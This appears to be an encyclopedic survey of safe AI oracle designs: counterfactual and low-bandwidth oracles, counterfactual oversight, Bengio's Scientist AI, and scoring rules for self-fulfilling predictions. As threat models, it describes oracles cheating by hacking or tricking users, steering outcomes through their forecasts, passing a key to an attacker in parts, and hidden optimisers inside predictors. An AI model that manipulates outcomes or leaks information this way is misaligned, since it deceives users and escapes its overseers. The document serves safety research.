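The reward can also depend on Alice's own judgement. Suppose she has a list of a thousand research projects and wants to know which is most likely to succeed. She funds the project the oracle picks and another drawn at random, then rewards the oracle if she considers its choice better. She doesn't have to define success in advance if the oracle can predict her eventual verdict. A counterfactual oracle needs a question that a machine can score, so it is less suited to vague goals like this.

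#### Questions whose best answer survives being read

People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so it can still make self-fulfilling prophecies. Armstrong recommends asking it "top-answer-preserving" questions, for which the answer with the highest expected reward if the oracle says nothing also has the highest expected reward once people read it. Reading an answer may change the outcome, but not which answer is best. In symbols, the same o maximises both 𝔼(R(o) | ∅), the expected reward for o when nobody hears an answer, and 𝔼(R(o) | o), the expected reward for o after the oracle announces it.

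Another of Armstrong's experiments used a rule that can violate this condition. The network received a list of 14 of the 26 companies and had to name the most profitable. Being named added 10 to the profit of every second company (A, C, E and so on) and took 10 from the profit of the others. Suppose that company A is not on the list, and that B and C have the highest baselines, averaging 22 and 21. If the oracle names B, B's profit falls to 12, and C earns more. If it names C, C's profit rises to 31, and the answer is correct. An oracle rewarded for correct answers will name C, although B would probably have been the most profitable if the oracle had given no answer.

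#### Why each answer needs its own reward

A short list of answers is little use for large questions, so Alice may want to combine several answers. Armstrong shows how this can go wrong with an example of a hundred doors, one hiding a prize and the rest hiding traps. The key is 6 bits long, and Alice considers any list of fewer than 32 answers safe. A hundred doors is too many for one oracle, so she asks two oracles for one digit each of the door's number, which gives each oracle only ten possible answers.

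Neither oracle can send all 6 bits of the key, but each can send half, because 3 bits require only eight different answers. Alice has to hear both digits before she can open a door and reward anyone, so neither oracle has received its reward when Eve completes the key. The oracles may not need to communicate to do this. If the first oracle expects the second to finish the key whenever only a few bits are missing, it has reason to supply the earlier part.

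Armstrong's remedy is to arrange the task so that Alice can check and reward each answer before she asks for the next. In his example, there are ten doors with another ten behind each, and a sign behind the correct first door marks it as the right path. Alice rewards the first oracle when she sees the sign, which ends its episode, so half a key would have earned it no reward. The best questions for low-bandwidth oracles therefore break down into small parts that Alice can verify one at a time.

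This arrangement fails if the oracle cares about later episodes, because it could send the key a few bits at a time over many questions and collect its reward at the end, however short each list was.

### Four oracles in one simulation

In 2019 Armstrong compared both designs with two less restricted oracles in a simulation. Each turn, an oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, and the program then generates an outcome that depends partly on x. The oracle's loss is the squared difference between x and the outcome.

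The reaction function has an unstable fixed point at −2 and a stable one at 4. Armstrong also varied the noise in the outcome. The outcome has no noise when x is below −2.5, noise with a standard deviation of 1 when x is between −2.5 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of x when x is above 1. A tiny region around 2.5 represents cheating, such as hacking the computer or tricking the user, and gives the oracle a perfect score.

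| Oracle | How it chooses | Where it settles | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its influence | Averages all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 at 4, 9 at −5 |
| Low-bandwidth | Tries the 11 whole numbers, then repeats the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | Tries 101 values in steps of 0.1, then repeats the best | 2.5, the cheating point | 0 |
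| Counterfactual | Averages outcomes from erased turns only | 1 | 1 on erased turns, 2 on read turns |

The oracle that ignores its own influence starts from a random number, then predicts the average of the outcomes it has seen. Over 1,000 runs of 10,000 turns, it usually ended at the stable fixed point, where the noise is large. In the other runs, its predictions kept falling until they reached the lower limit. Its loss was lower while learning than after it settled. This oracle never searches for an influential answer, but its answers still influence the outcome, and it can end up repeating a self-fulfilling forecast that scores very poorly.

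The low-bandwidth oracle spends its first 1,000 turns trying the permitted numbers. It favours −2 and −3, which are equally good. When it answers −2, the forecast is right on average but the outcome is noisy. When it answers −3, the outcome is always −4. The best honest answer, −2.5, has an expected loss of only 0.25, but it is not one of the permitted numbers.

The cheating point, 2.5, is not on the list either, since it is not a whole number. If the list had included it, this oracle would have cheated just like the high-bandwidth one. The simulation therefore illustrates how much a low-bandwidth oracle's safety depends on which answers its makers permit.

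On one turn in ten, an erasure replaces the counterfactual oracle's announced number with 0. The average outcome after an announcement of 0 is 1, so the oracle soon settles on 1. The cheating point, 2.5, doesn't help it, because that answer works only if it reaches the outside world, which never happens on a scored turn.

Armstrong reports that this oracle's loss converges to 0, but that figure covers only the gap between the oracle's answer and the average outcome on erased turns. Individual outcomes vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1, which no answer can reduce, so the expected squared error is 1, the same as for the low-bandwidth oracle. On turns when people read the answer, an announcement of 1 raises the average outcome to 2, and the expected squared error is 2.

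The simulation also simplifies erasure by sending out a 0 instead of hiding the answer. This produces f(0), the reaction to an announcement of zero, rather than f(∅), the reaction to no announcement. A real company would probably behave differently after its oracle announced zero profit than after hearing nothing.

### Cutting the path between answer and reward

Several researchers have restated the design using causal influence diagrams, which show a decision as a square, a reward as a diamond and other variables as circles, with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram for an ordinary oracle has an arrow from its answer to the state of the world, and another from the state of the world to its reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) proves that a system can have an incentive to influence a variable only if some path of arrows leads from that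 variable to the reward. An ordinary oracle has such a path from the state of the world, so it may have an incentive to influence the world, and its answer gives it a way to do so.

The paper describes the counterfactual oracle as a coin flip between two modes:

- In "read mode", people read the answer and the reward is always 0. The arrows into the reward disappear, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world.
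- In "reward mode", nobody reads the answer, and a machine gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The arrow from the answer to the world disappears. The oracle would still benefit from a more convenient world, but cannot bring one about.

In both modes, the path from the answer through the world to the reward has a gap.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the setup as a "twin network", a single causal diagram containing the actual world, in which people read the answer, and a counterfactual copy, in which they don't. The reward depends only on the copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

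These results depend on the diagrams being accurate. If an erased answer can leak, the diagram is missing an arrow and the conclusion no longer follows. *Understanding Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its diagrams effectively assume causal decision theory, in which an agent evaluates an action only by what the action causes. An oracle that reasoned differently might see a benefit where the diagram has no path.

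#### A predictor without a reward

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward at all. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) replied that it did not, because a program that only predicts the next observation in a sequence can play the same role. Whenever an erasure occurs, the program receives a special message e as part of its history. On every turn, whether or not it has received e, it gives the best prediction of the next observation assuming e has just arrived.

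If y is the next observation, h the history, and p and p′ any two predictions, the requirement that nothing leaks becomes

P(y | h, e, p) = P(y | h, e, p′).

After an erasure, in other words, the probability of each observation is the same whatever the program predicted.

Armstrong argues that this makes the answers easier to interpret. A forecaster who allows for her readers' reactions has to find a number that stays correct after they react, and people may have no idea what that number will be. A counterfactual prediction is simply an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had seen it, so its definition contains, in Armstrong's words, "no loops".

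He also suggests comparing the program's prediction assuming an erasure with its prediction without that assumption. For the company in the first section, these would be 6 and 10.5, and the difference of 4.5 indicates how far a published forecast could move the profit. Users could treat a large difference as a warning that a question gives the oracle considerable influence. They would need to be careful with the second number, though, because publishing it would bring back the influence the first number was meant to avoid.

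#### Erasures that occur only in the oracle's model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, moves the erasures from the real world into the oracle's calculations. His oracle learns how the world works from real observations and uses that knowledge to build a "planning world" in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that best predicts events in the planning world, then displays that answer on a screen in the real world.

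Users of this oracle would always get an answer. But the learning system has a harder task, because it must predict how people would react to a blank screen they never see. Holtman notes that the random erasures in the original design solve this problem, and he compares them to exploration, in which a learning system occasionally tries an unusual action to find out what happens. A more sophisticated system might instead learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since they learned nothing from that answer about the present question.

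The choice between the two versions therefore depends partly on how far we trust the oracle to extrapolate. Real erasures provide direct evidence of what happens when nobody reads an answer. Without them, the oracle has to infer this from situations in which people did read something.

Holtman also points out that people who ask about future risks usually want to stop the prediction from coming true. An oracle rewarded for being right after people read its warnings would have reason to avoid warnings that worked. A counterfactual oracle's score doesn't fall when its warning helps prevent the disaster it predicted.

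### Random checks on a working system

Christiano used similar randomisation to supervise machines that act on their own. In *human in the counterfactual loop*, he considers systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars. Human supervisors are too slow and expensive to approve every decision. Each time such a system needs guidance, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%. On heads, it consults a human. Whatever the result, it predicts the feedback a human would give if the coin came up heads and uses this prediction to make its decision.

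At that rate, a system that made a million decisions a day would consult a human about ten times. The human could study each case carefully, because the system does not wait for the reply. Christiano argues against reducing the probability to zero, because the supervisors need practice and weaker systems need examples of human judgement to learn from. The Future of Life Institute's grant summary, *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, lists a recommended award of $50,000 for his work on the idea at the University of California, Berkeley.

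Armstrong's oracle is scored only when its answer is erased, so the scored answer affects no one. Christiano's system acts on its prediction even when it consults a human to score it. The human's feedback may come much later, and if they have seen the results of the decision by then, the prediction may have influenced the feedback.

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, another of Christiano's posts, relates the scheme to ordinary machine learning. Developers usually collect examples, label them with correct answers, train a system and put it to use. The system may then fail because the world has changed, or because it learned a pattern that held only in the training data. Christiano proposes that developers keep labelling a random sample of real cases, chosen only after the system has made its decision. If the system cannot predict which cases will be sampled, it cannot tell training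 from use, so good behaviour on the sample is strong evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. He expects most applications to need less than this, but thinks a nearly foolproof method is useful to have in mind when considering extreme cases.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, made the connection to Armstrong's design explicit in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). As the title suggests, he sees an erasure simply as the selection of an episode for training. His version of the design has four elements:

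- **Supervised training.** An automatic system compares the oracle's output with a correct answer, or label, and adjusts the oracle to reduce the difference.
- **Independent labels.** The output stays isolated until the label exists, so it cannot influence the label. People may see the question, but not the oracle's answer.
- **Online learning.** Training continues for as long as the oracle is in use.
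- **Random selection.** Any episode may turn out to be a training episode, and the oracle cannot predict which.

The second element closes the gap in Christiano's scheme, because nobody acts on the oracle's output before the label exists. The third lets the oracle adapt when the world changes, although Dai warns that the oracle might perform very badly, and perhaps harmfully, while it adjusts.

A developer could build Dai's version from familiar parts, such as a predictor, a store of hidden outputs and a random number generator. But Dai rejects the claim that the counterfactual oracle is safe as it stands. He first argued that a scorer that only measures the distance between an output and a label would be secure, then changed his mind. He also doubts that training would reliably produce a system with the intended goal.

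## Training a predictor that has no stake in what its answers cause

The makers of a counterfactual oracle still score it on real events, so they have to keep hiding some of its answers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, propose training a system on a fixed body of data instead, with no scores from deployment. What happens after someone reads an answer would then have no effect on the system's score.

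LawZero argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training an assistant to please its users teaches it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, which leads to flattery and to goals nobody intended. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a model trained to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares the system he wants with the laws of physics, which yield predictions without preferring any outcome. Such a system could forecast that a gloomy report would start a bank run, but it would have no reason to issue the report in order to start one.

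### Questions about a world where the answer is deleted

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research plan for a predictor that has no stake in what its answers cause, called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. Its inference machine then answers questions by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions.

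A system that only answers questions could still influence events by making the world more predictable or by choosing among self-fulfilling answers.

The first defence is to isolate training from the outside world. The system adjusts only its own parameters to fit a static dataset, and it keeps no memory from one question to the next.

The designers also want every question to have exactly one correct answer. The probability of A given B is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B. If B is impossible, this becomes zero divided by zero, and any number satisfies the training objective. A hidden process inside the system could then pick a number based on the effects that answer would have, so the designers would reject questions with contradictory conditions.

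To avoid self-fulfilling answers, users can ask about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. A depositor would ask how likely a bank is to fail if nobody sees the reply, and the correct answer would be the baseline. As in Holtman's design, the deletion happens only in the system's model. But deletion has to be possible given the data, because a question with an impossible condition has no definite answer.

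A second copy of the Scientist AI could then estimate whether showing the answer to people would do harm. It could block the answer but not change it.

Bengio and colleagues also consider theories that explain the data but contain hidden goals. In their scheme, each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions would divide that probability by 1,024. To make up for this, the theory would have to make the observed data 1,024 times more probable than a rival theory without the hidden goals does. The researchers expect hidden goals to make predictions worse, because planning uses up limited computing power, but they call for more research on this threat.

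### How the 2026 predictor learns

In 2026, the group restated the design as a set of formal requirements. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. The first requirement is to store each claim in the data as an event, because most text records what people claim, and some of those claims are false or manipulative. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, a company states on a certain date that its product is safe. The dataset records that the company made this statement, not that the product is safe.

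The product's safety and the company's wish to sell the product become separate, unobserved facts that may each help explain the statement. A component called the Explainer proposes such facts, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. This is meant to let users ask whether the product is safe instead of what a person would probably write about it.

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from updating prior beliefs on all the evidence. If P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records, the correct answer to question y in context x is

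Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Training adjusts the Predictor Q to reduce a loss J(Q), which is zero only when Q gives the same answer as Pₙ to every question. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates Pₙ without regard to the effects of its answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its data is incomplete or its prior is mistaken.

Consequence-invariant training means that no part of the process may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its deployed answers cause. The rule applies to how developers choose between predictors as well as to the loss function. An intensive care unit that tried ten forecasting programs and kept the one with the lowest error would break it, because each program's forecasts affected which patients died. Developers may add later events to a new dataset and train a new predictor on it, but they may not use those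 events to choose between predictors. They therefore couldn't judge a predictor by its record in use, which is the most natural way to judge a forecaster.

The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical version of the rule. One can swap the labels of possible futures that are equally likely under the prior, such as heads and tails for tomorrow's toss of a fair coin, while keeping the past fixed. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled copy the same way.

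The paper gives an example of what this symmetry can prevent. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. Any probability between ¼ and ¾ that the Predictor announces for a step to the right becomes the actual probability. A predictor that favoured position 5 could therefore steer the marker there by announcing ¾ whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and ¼ whenever it was to the right.

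A predictor that is unaffected by swapping left and right cannot steer the marker towards 5. It must push the marker left at −3 exactly as hard as it pushes it right at 3, whereas steering towards 5 requires a push to the right in both places. The predictor can still steer towards 0, because the swap leaves that behaviour unchanged.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the target Pₙ has this symmetry. They require it only of the training process, not of every predictor that arises during training, because a randomly initialised network will almost certainly lack it. They have not yet worked out exactly how the mathematical version relates to the plain rule.

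### Forecasting its own influence

The 2025 proposal avoided self-fulfilling answers by asking about a world without the answer. In the 2026 design, the Predictor can also forecast what happens when people read a particular answer. Its designers write this as

Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

In the study of causation, "do" means that someone sets a value instead of observing it. If depositors observe that a careful forecaster has announced a 90% chance of failure, they learn that the bank was probably weak already. If someone sets the announcement to 90%, the announcement may cause a run but is not evidence about the bank's past. The Predictor must therefore let "do" change its probabilities for future events but not for past ones.

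As q varies, this expression gives the Predictor's estimate of the reaction function, f(q). The designers suggest teaching the Predictor about such effects with toy cases in which predictions influence outcomes. During training, no signal passes back through the released answer, so the Predictor learns what an answer would cause without being trained to cause it.

A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for a self-fulfilling answer, a number q that the Predictor would still give after q is released. For the start-up founder in Heitzig's example, it would find 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig would report a set of values, but the scaffold chooses one by explicit criteria that people have audited. It might, for example, choose the answer with the lowest predicted probability of a harmful event H specified by the designers. If H is the failure of the start-up, the scaffold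 announces 0.9.

Someone still has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough here, because it affects only the release of answers and the safety analysis, and the Predictor is never trained to cause or prevent harm.

The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. The Predictor estimates the probability of H if people read the answer and if they receive none. The scaffold converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if reading it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α.

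In the bank example, the probability of failure is 0.3 if depositors hear nothing and 0.2 + 0.6p if they read a forecast p. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 0.5. Releasing it raises the log-odds of failure by 0.85, from −0.85 to 0, so the scaffold would withhold the forecast if α were 0.5 and release it if α were 1. The method assumes that giving no answer is the cautious choice, which may be false for a patient waiting for a diagnosis.

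If no answer is self-fulfilling, the scaffold can choose the one that comes closest. In Hudson's intensive care example, that is a forecast of 70%, which leaves patients without extra care and understates their true risk of 90%. An oracle scored on outcomes would give the same harmful forecast.

The guardrail may not catch it either. If patients with no forecast get no extra care, their risk is also 90%, so releasing the forecast adds no harm by this measure. A written rule that put patients' survival first could avoid the problem by requiring a forecast of 90%, but the extra care would then reduce the risk to 20%, making the forecast wrong by 70 points. In this case, moving the choice from the Predictor to the scaffold lets people inspect it, but the outcome still depends on which rule they write.

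### The safety bound

Training starts from a random network and may pass through many imperfect predictors before it approaches Pₙ. The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that the predictor at any given step is dangerous. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a second threshold, A_safe, compared with never answering. The probabilities in this definition come from Pₙ, not from the unknown truth about the world.

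The theorem groups predictors into loss bands, each containing predictors with similar values of J. It uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the networks are still random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training may multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

The bound is

P(dangerous predictor at step t) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

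The proof adds up the chance of a dangerous predictor over all bands. Each band contributes the chance that training is in that band times the dangerous fraction there. By the definition of C_bad, that fraction is at most C_bad times its starting value, and the starting value is at most R_shell. The chances of being in each band add up to 1, so the total is at most C_bad times R_shell.

Suppose that at most one random predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training multiplies this fraction by no more than 1,000. The chance of a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. The strength of the theorem's guarantee therefore depends on these two numbers. Bengio and colleagues state that neither can be computed directly in practice, and they report no measured value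 for either.

| Claim | Support in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| The target Pₙ is consequence-invariant | Proof |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proof, assuming that a finite C_bad exists |
| R_shell is small | Informal argument |
| C_bad is small | Informal argument |
| The Predictor approaches Pₙ with enough computing power | Assumption |
| Pₙ itself is safe behind the guardrail | Assumption |

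The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The paper presents this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Errors in a neural network often share a cause. If a single misunderstanding of one style of conversation produced all 10,000 errors, and 1% of predictors had it, the dangerous fraction would be 1%. The size of R_shell therefore depends mainly on how strongly harmful errors are correlated, which cannot be determined by counting them.

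An appendix deals with this more carefully. It bounds the dangerous fraction within a band by

exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ).

Here d is roughly the number of questions on which predictors can differ, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous patterns become rare as d grows. N counts the patterns of error that could produce the harm, and K_μ allows for a starting distribution that happens to favour them. K measures how much information about which predictors are dangerous accidentally reaches the training algorithm, for example through its gradients. If dΨ is much larger than the other terms, the fraction is tiny. But according to the appendix, Ψ can fall sharply if harmful errors lie in directions that many predictors share and that barely affect the loss.

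The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariant training, which does not reward predictors for the effects of their predictions. The algorithm could therefore favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This removes one clear reason for C_bad to be large, but it does not quantify how much the algorithm might favour them by accident.

Researchers could try to refute these claims by searching for dangerous predictors within narrow ranges of loss. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would be only weak evidence that it is, since the researchers might have missed them. Low-loss ranges would be especially hard to sample because a random network almost never predicts well.

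### Hidden optimisers

A common objection is that training for accuracy might still produce an optimiser inside the network, a process that pursues its own goals while predicting well enough that training doesn't remove it. Bengio and colleagues reply that this cannot happen at the exact minimum of the loss, where the Predictor gives the same answers as Pₙ. Before that point, a dangerous optimiser would have to cause a coordinated set of false safety judgements, so it would be one of the rare cases the theorem covers.

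They also rely on the Explainer. When the Predictor uses a chain of reasoning, it has to assign a probability to each step, and inconsistent probabilities increase the loss. A hidden plan would therefore tend either to show up in the explanations or to make the predictions worse. They concede that this does not fully solve the problem, because a network may contain information it cannot express in words.

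How strongly the loss discourages such a plan depends on the weight training gives to the relevant questions. The designers require some minimum weight on questions about safety. Suppose it is 1%, spread evenly over a billion questions. If an optimiser gave false answers to 10,000 of them, those questions would carry only one ten-millionth of the total weight. The loss might hardly change, and the case for safety would again depend on C_bad and R_shell.

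### Exclusions, criticism and tests

The guarantee covers only harm that arises from the Predictor's own misalignment. It excludes deliberate misuse of an honest predictor and errors caused by too little data or computing power. If the dataset contains no sign of a hazard, Pₙ will fail to predict it. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee holds when several predictors interact, and they do not cover attackers who choose the training data to produce harmful answers.

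The guardrail limits the harm from each answer, but even a single predictor can exceed that limit over many answers. Suppose each released answer raises the log-odds of H by 0.05, below a threshold of 0.1. If the increases added up, 100 answers would multiply the odds by about 148, raising a risk of 1 in 1,000 to about 13%. The paper therefore treats the safety of the whole series as a separate condition that developers must check or assume.

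Outside criticism of the 2025 design includes a forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*. Its author expects the design to run into the same kind of alignment failures as AI agents and doubts that the method would work in practice or in theory. The 2026 paper leaves part of the first objection unanswered, because a scaffold that proposes actions and consults the Predictor can itself be an agent, and the theorem does not cover the safety of such systems.

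In the discussion of *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, one participant objected that a system that never interacts with its environment would only index existing knowledge and would not be a scientist. The 2025 paper had proposed that the system would suggest informative experiments, people would run them, and the results would go into the next dataset. That answers the objection in principle, though the system would learn more slowly than one that ran its own experiments.

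It is still unclear whether the design would work in practice. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the proposed inference methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and it lists requirements for converting raw text into recorded claims but gives no finished algorithm. It suggests that fine-tuning an existing language model on text converted this way could provide evidence about the design's advantages in safety and accurate reasoning, although the full design would not start from an existing language model. It also proposes asking the Predictor about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, to check that it distinguishes the two.

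Lu and Bengio (September 2026) combine the Predictor with conventional software controls, independent verification and monitoring, so that other safeguards remain if its estimates are wrong.

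## Accepting the influence and fixing how the answer is chosen

People consult an oracle because they want its answer to change what they do. Heitzig therefore sees no reason to remove the oracle's influence, and he thinks a forecast for a world where nobody reads it describes the wrong world. He is concerned that many questions have several self-fulfilling answers. A capable system could learn to manipulate whatever rule picks between them to get outcomes it prefers.

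On this view, designers should stop the oracle from choosing between answers, or at least from gaining by the choice. They could do this by changing the scoring rule, the training method, the number of oracles or the form of the answer.

### Looking for a better scoring rule

In the earlier bank example, the squared error gave the oracle a reason to announce a false probability. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem for every reaction function. Whatever the rule, readers could react so that exactly one answer is self-fulfilling but another has a better expected score.

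The proof begins with readers who make every forecast come true, so that f(p) = p. Every answer is then self-fulfilling, but under the squared error, announcing 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25, while announcing 0.9 has one of 0.09. If the readers' reaction is slightly weaker, with f(p) = 0.99p + 0.005, only 0.5 is still self-fulfilling. Announcing 0.9 makes the true probability 0.896, which gives an expected penalty of about 0.093, so the oracle still scores much better with this false answer than with 0.5.

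This example needs very suggestible readers, but the problem is general. With the formula for proper scoring rules from the first section, the expected score for announcing p is g(p) + (f(p) − p)g′(p). A small increase in p changes this score at the rate

g″(p)(f(p) − p) + g′(p)f′(p).

The first term is the gain from moving the forecast closer to the truth. The second is the gain from moving the truth. At the best answer, unless it is exactly 0 or 1, the two terms cancel, and therefore

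p − f(p) = f′(p) · g′(p)/g″(p).

For the squared error of a single probability, g(p) = p² − p, and the equation becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − ½).

The error in the forecast equals the strength of the oracle's influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from even odds. This error is zero only if the oracle has no influence at that point or the forecast is exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a smooth reaction function drawn at random has zero probability of having an answer strictly between 0 and 1 that is both self-fulfilling and score-maximising.

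The same equation limits the error to half the steepest slope of f, because no probability is more than ½ away from even odds. If raising the forecast by 10 percentage points never moves the true probability by more than 3, the forecast is wrong by at most 15 points. The error reaches this limit when f(p) = 0.15 + 0.3p, because the oracle then scores best by announcing 0, which makes the true probability 0.15. Under the logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster with the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, the error is at most about 0.22 times the steepest slope.

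Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 reaction functions for questions with five possible outcomes. They drew the reaction to each fully confident forecast at random and blended these reactions for the forecasts in between. After discarding 52 runs that took too long, they measured the distance between the score-maximising forecast and the resulting probabilities, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences. The average was 0.10 and the median 0.076. A forecast that puts one outcome about 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low has a distance of about 0.10. The error correlated only moderately with the strength of the influence (0.31) and somewhat more with the distance of the self-fulfilling answer from equal odds (0.41).

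These figures describe randomly generated reactions, not real readers, but they show that errors of several points are normal in this model and don't depend on contrived cases.

#### A rule that works for two outcomes

If a question has only two outcomes and the designer knows a limit on how strongly readers react to the forecast, she can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as she likes. One such rule sets g′(p) = e^(Kp) with a large K. Then g′/g″ is 1/K everywhere, and the error is at most the steepest slope of the readers' reaction divided by K. With a slope of at most 0.6 and K = 60, the forecast is never wrong by more than one percentage point.

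But under this rule, the penalty for an error depends on the true probability. With K = 60, the rule penalizes the same small error about 22,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A system trained on such scores might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

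With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In that case, the oracle can shift its forecast in a direction that barely affects the score for honesty, while readers react by making the outcome more predictable. The error that the proof shows to be unavoidable is only about 0.013 times the strength of the influence when that influence is weak, so the theorem does not imply that every rule must perform badly.

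### Training that ends at self-fulfilling answers

An oracle that compares answers by expected score will find the one that scores highest. Common training methods don't make this comparison, and many of them lead to a different answer.

In the bank example, the probability of failure is 0.2 + 0.6p after a forecast of p. If a half-trained oracle announces 0.4, the true probability is 0.44, and the two terms in the rate of change are 0.08 for accuracy and −0.12 for influence. A method that counts both terms lowers the forecast until it reaches 0, while one that counts only accuracy raises it until it reaches the self-fulfilling answer, 0.5.

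Ordinary gradient training counts only accuracy. The developers wait until the bank has failed or survived, then calculate how a different forecast would have changed the score given the same outcome. Programmers call this a "stop-gradient" because the calculation treats the outcome as a constant, even though the forecast helped to cause it. On average, the forecast p moves in proportion to f(p) − p, so it can settle only where f(p) = p.

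Oesterheld and colleagues find the same result for several other procedures:

- Developers repeatedly replace the forecast with the probability it produced, as in the first section's profit example. This converges whenever the slope of f stays below 1 in size.
- A learning system tries to do as well, on average, as an adviser who sees each forecast and knows the probabilities it produces but cannot change them. It succeeds in the long run exactly when the average gap between its forecasts and the true probabilities shrinks to zero. It may still wander between several self-fulfilling answers.
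- Many small traders bet in a market, and readers react to a weighted average of their forecasts. A trader with 1% of the weight has almost no influence, so under the squared error and a slope of 0.6 her own forecast is wrong by at most 0.3 points. One large trader can still distort the market's overall forecast.

In all of these procedures, the part that adjusts the forecast treats the resulting probabilities as fixed or can hardly affect them. Methods that try out answers and compare their scores bring the influence term back. Policy-gradient training is one example, because it makes a system more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Another is a search over training methods that keeps the one with the best total score, even if each method uses a stop-gradient. The averaging oracle and the high-bandwidth oracle in Armstrong's simulation differed in the same way.

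The convergence results also require readers' reactions to be weak enough. In Hudson's intensive care example, a sudden jump in the reaction makes training fluctuate around a threshold. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a trained network may pursue some other objective on new questions, which no analysis of the training signal rules out.

#### When a true forecast does harm

Even if training ends at a self-fulfilling answer, people may regret getting it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a run on a bank. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate once published, but the last two would make a run more likely than not.

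As with the founder's three answers, the squared error leaves a score-maximising oracle indifferent between 0.1 and 0.9. No strictly proper rule would make it pick the middle answer, because the expected score for a true forecast is a convex function of the probability, so one of the outer answers always scores higher. The exponential rule, which almost guarantees accuracy, gives a higher score to a higher self-fulfilling probability, so the oracle would give an answer near 0.9. The designer could reverse this by asking for the probability that no run occurs, but she would then be choosing which outcome the oracle brings about, and for most questions she would first have to work out which outcome is better.

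Training with a stop-gradient contains no such preference, but where it ends depends on where it starts. In this example, gradual training that starts from a forecast of 0.5 ends at 0.1, and training that starts from 0.7 ends at 0.9. Nobody is trying to cause a bank run in the second case, which is some protection against an oracle that seeks influence, but it doesn't protect the depositors from a run. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such an oracle only for questions with a single self-fulfilling answer that people would be happy to see come true, though recognising those questions requires knowing the reaction function.

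### Making predictors compete

A forecast changes events through what its readers do, so Hudson has them ask a separate question about each action they might take. An intensive care unit would ask for a patient's risk of death with and without extra care. Once the action is fixed, the forecast can't change the outcome further.

A single predictor can still influence which action the hospital takes. The patient's risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, so under the squared error the expected penalties for honest forecasts are 0.09 and 0.16. The predictor therefore has an incentive to make the hospital withhold care. It can do so by reporting the true 90% risk without care and a false, even higher risk with care. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody tests the false forecast.

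Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with one predictor, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) lets a decision-maker always take the action she would prefer if she knew the truth. An asymmetric rule could reward good outcomes, but the designers would then have to specify which outcomes count as good.

#### How the joint score works

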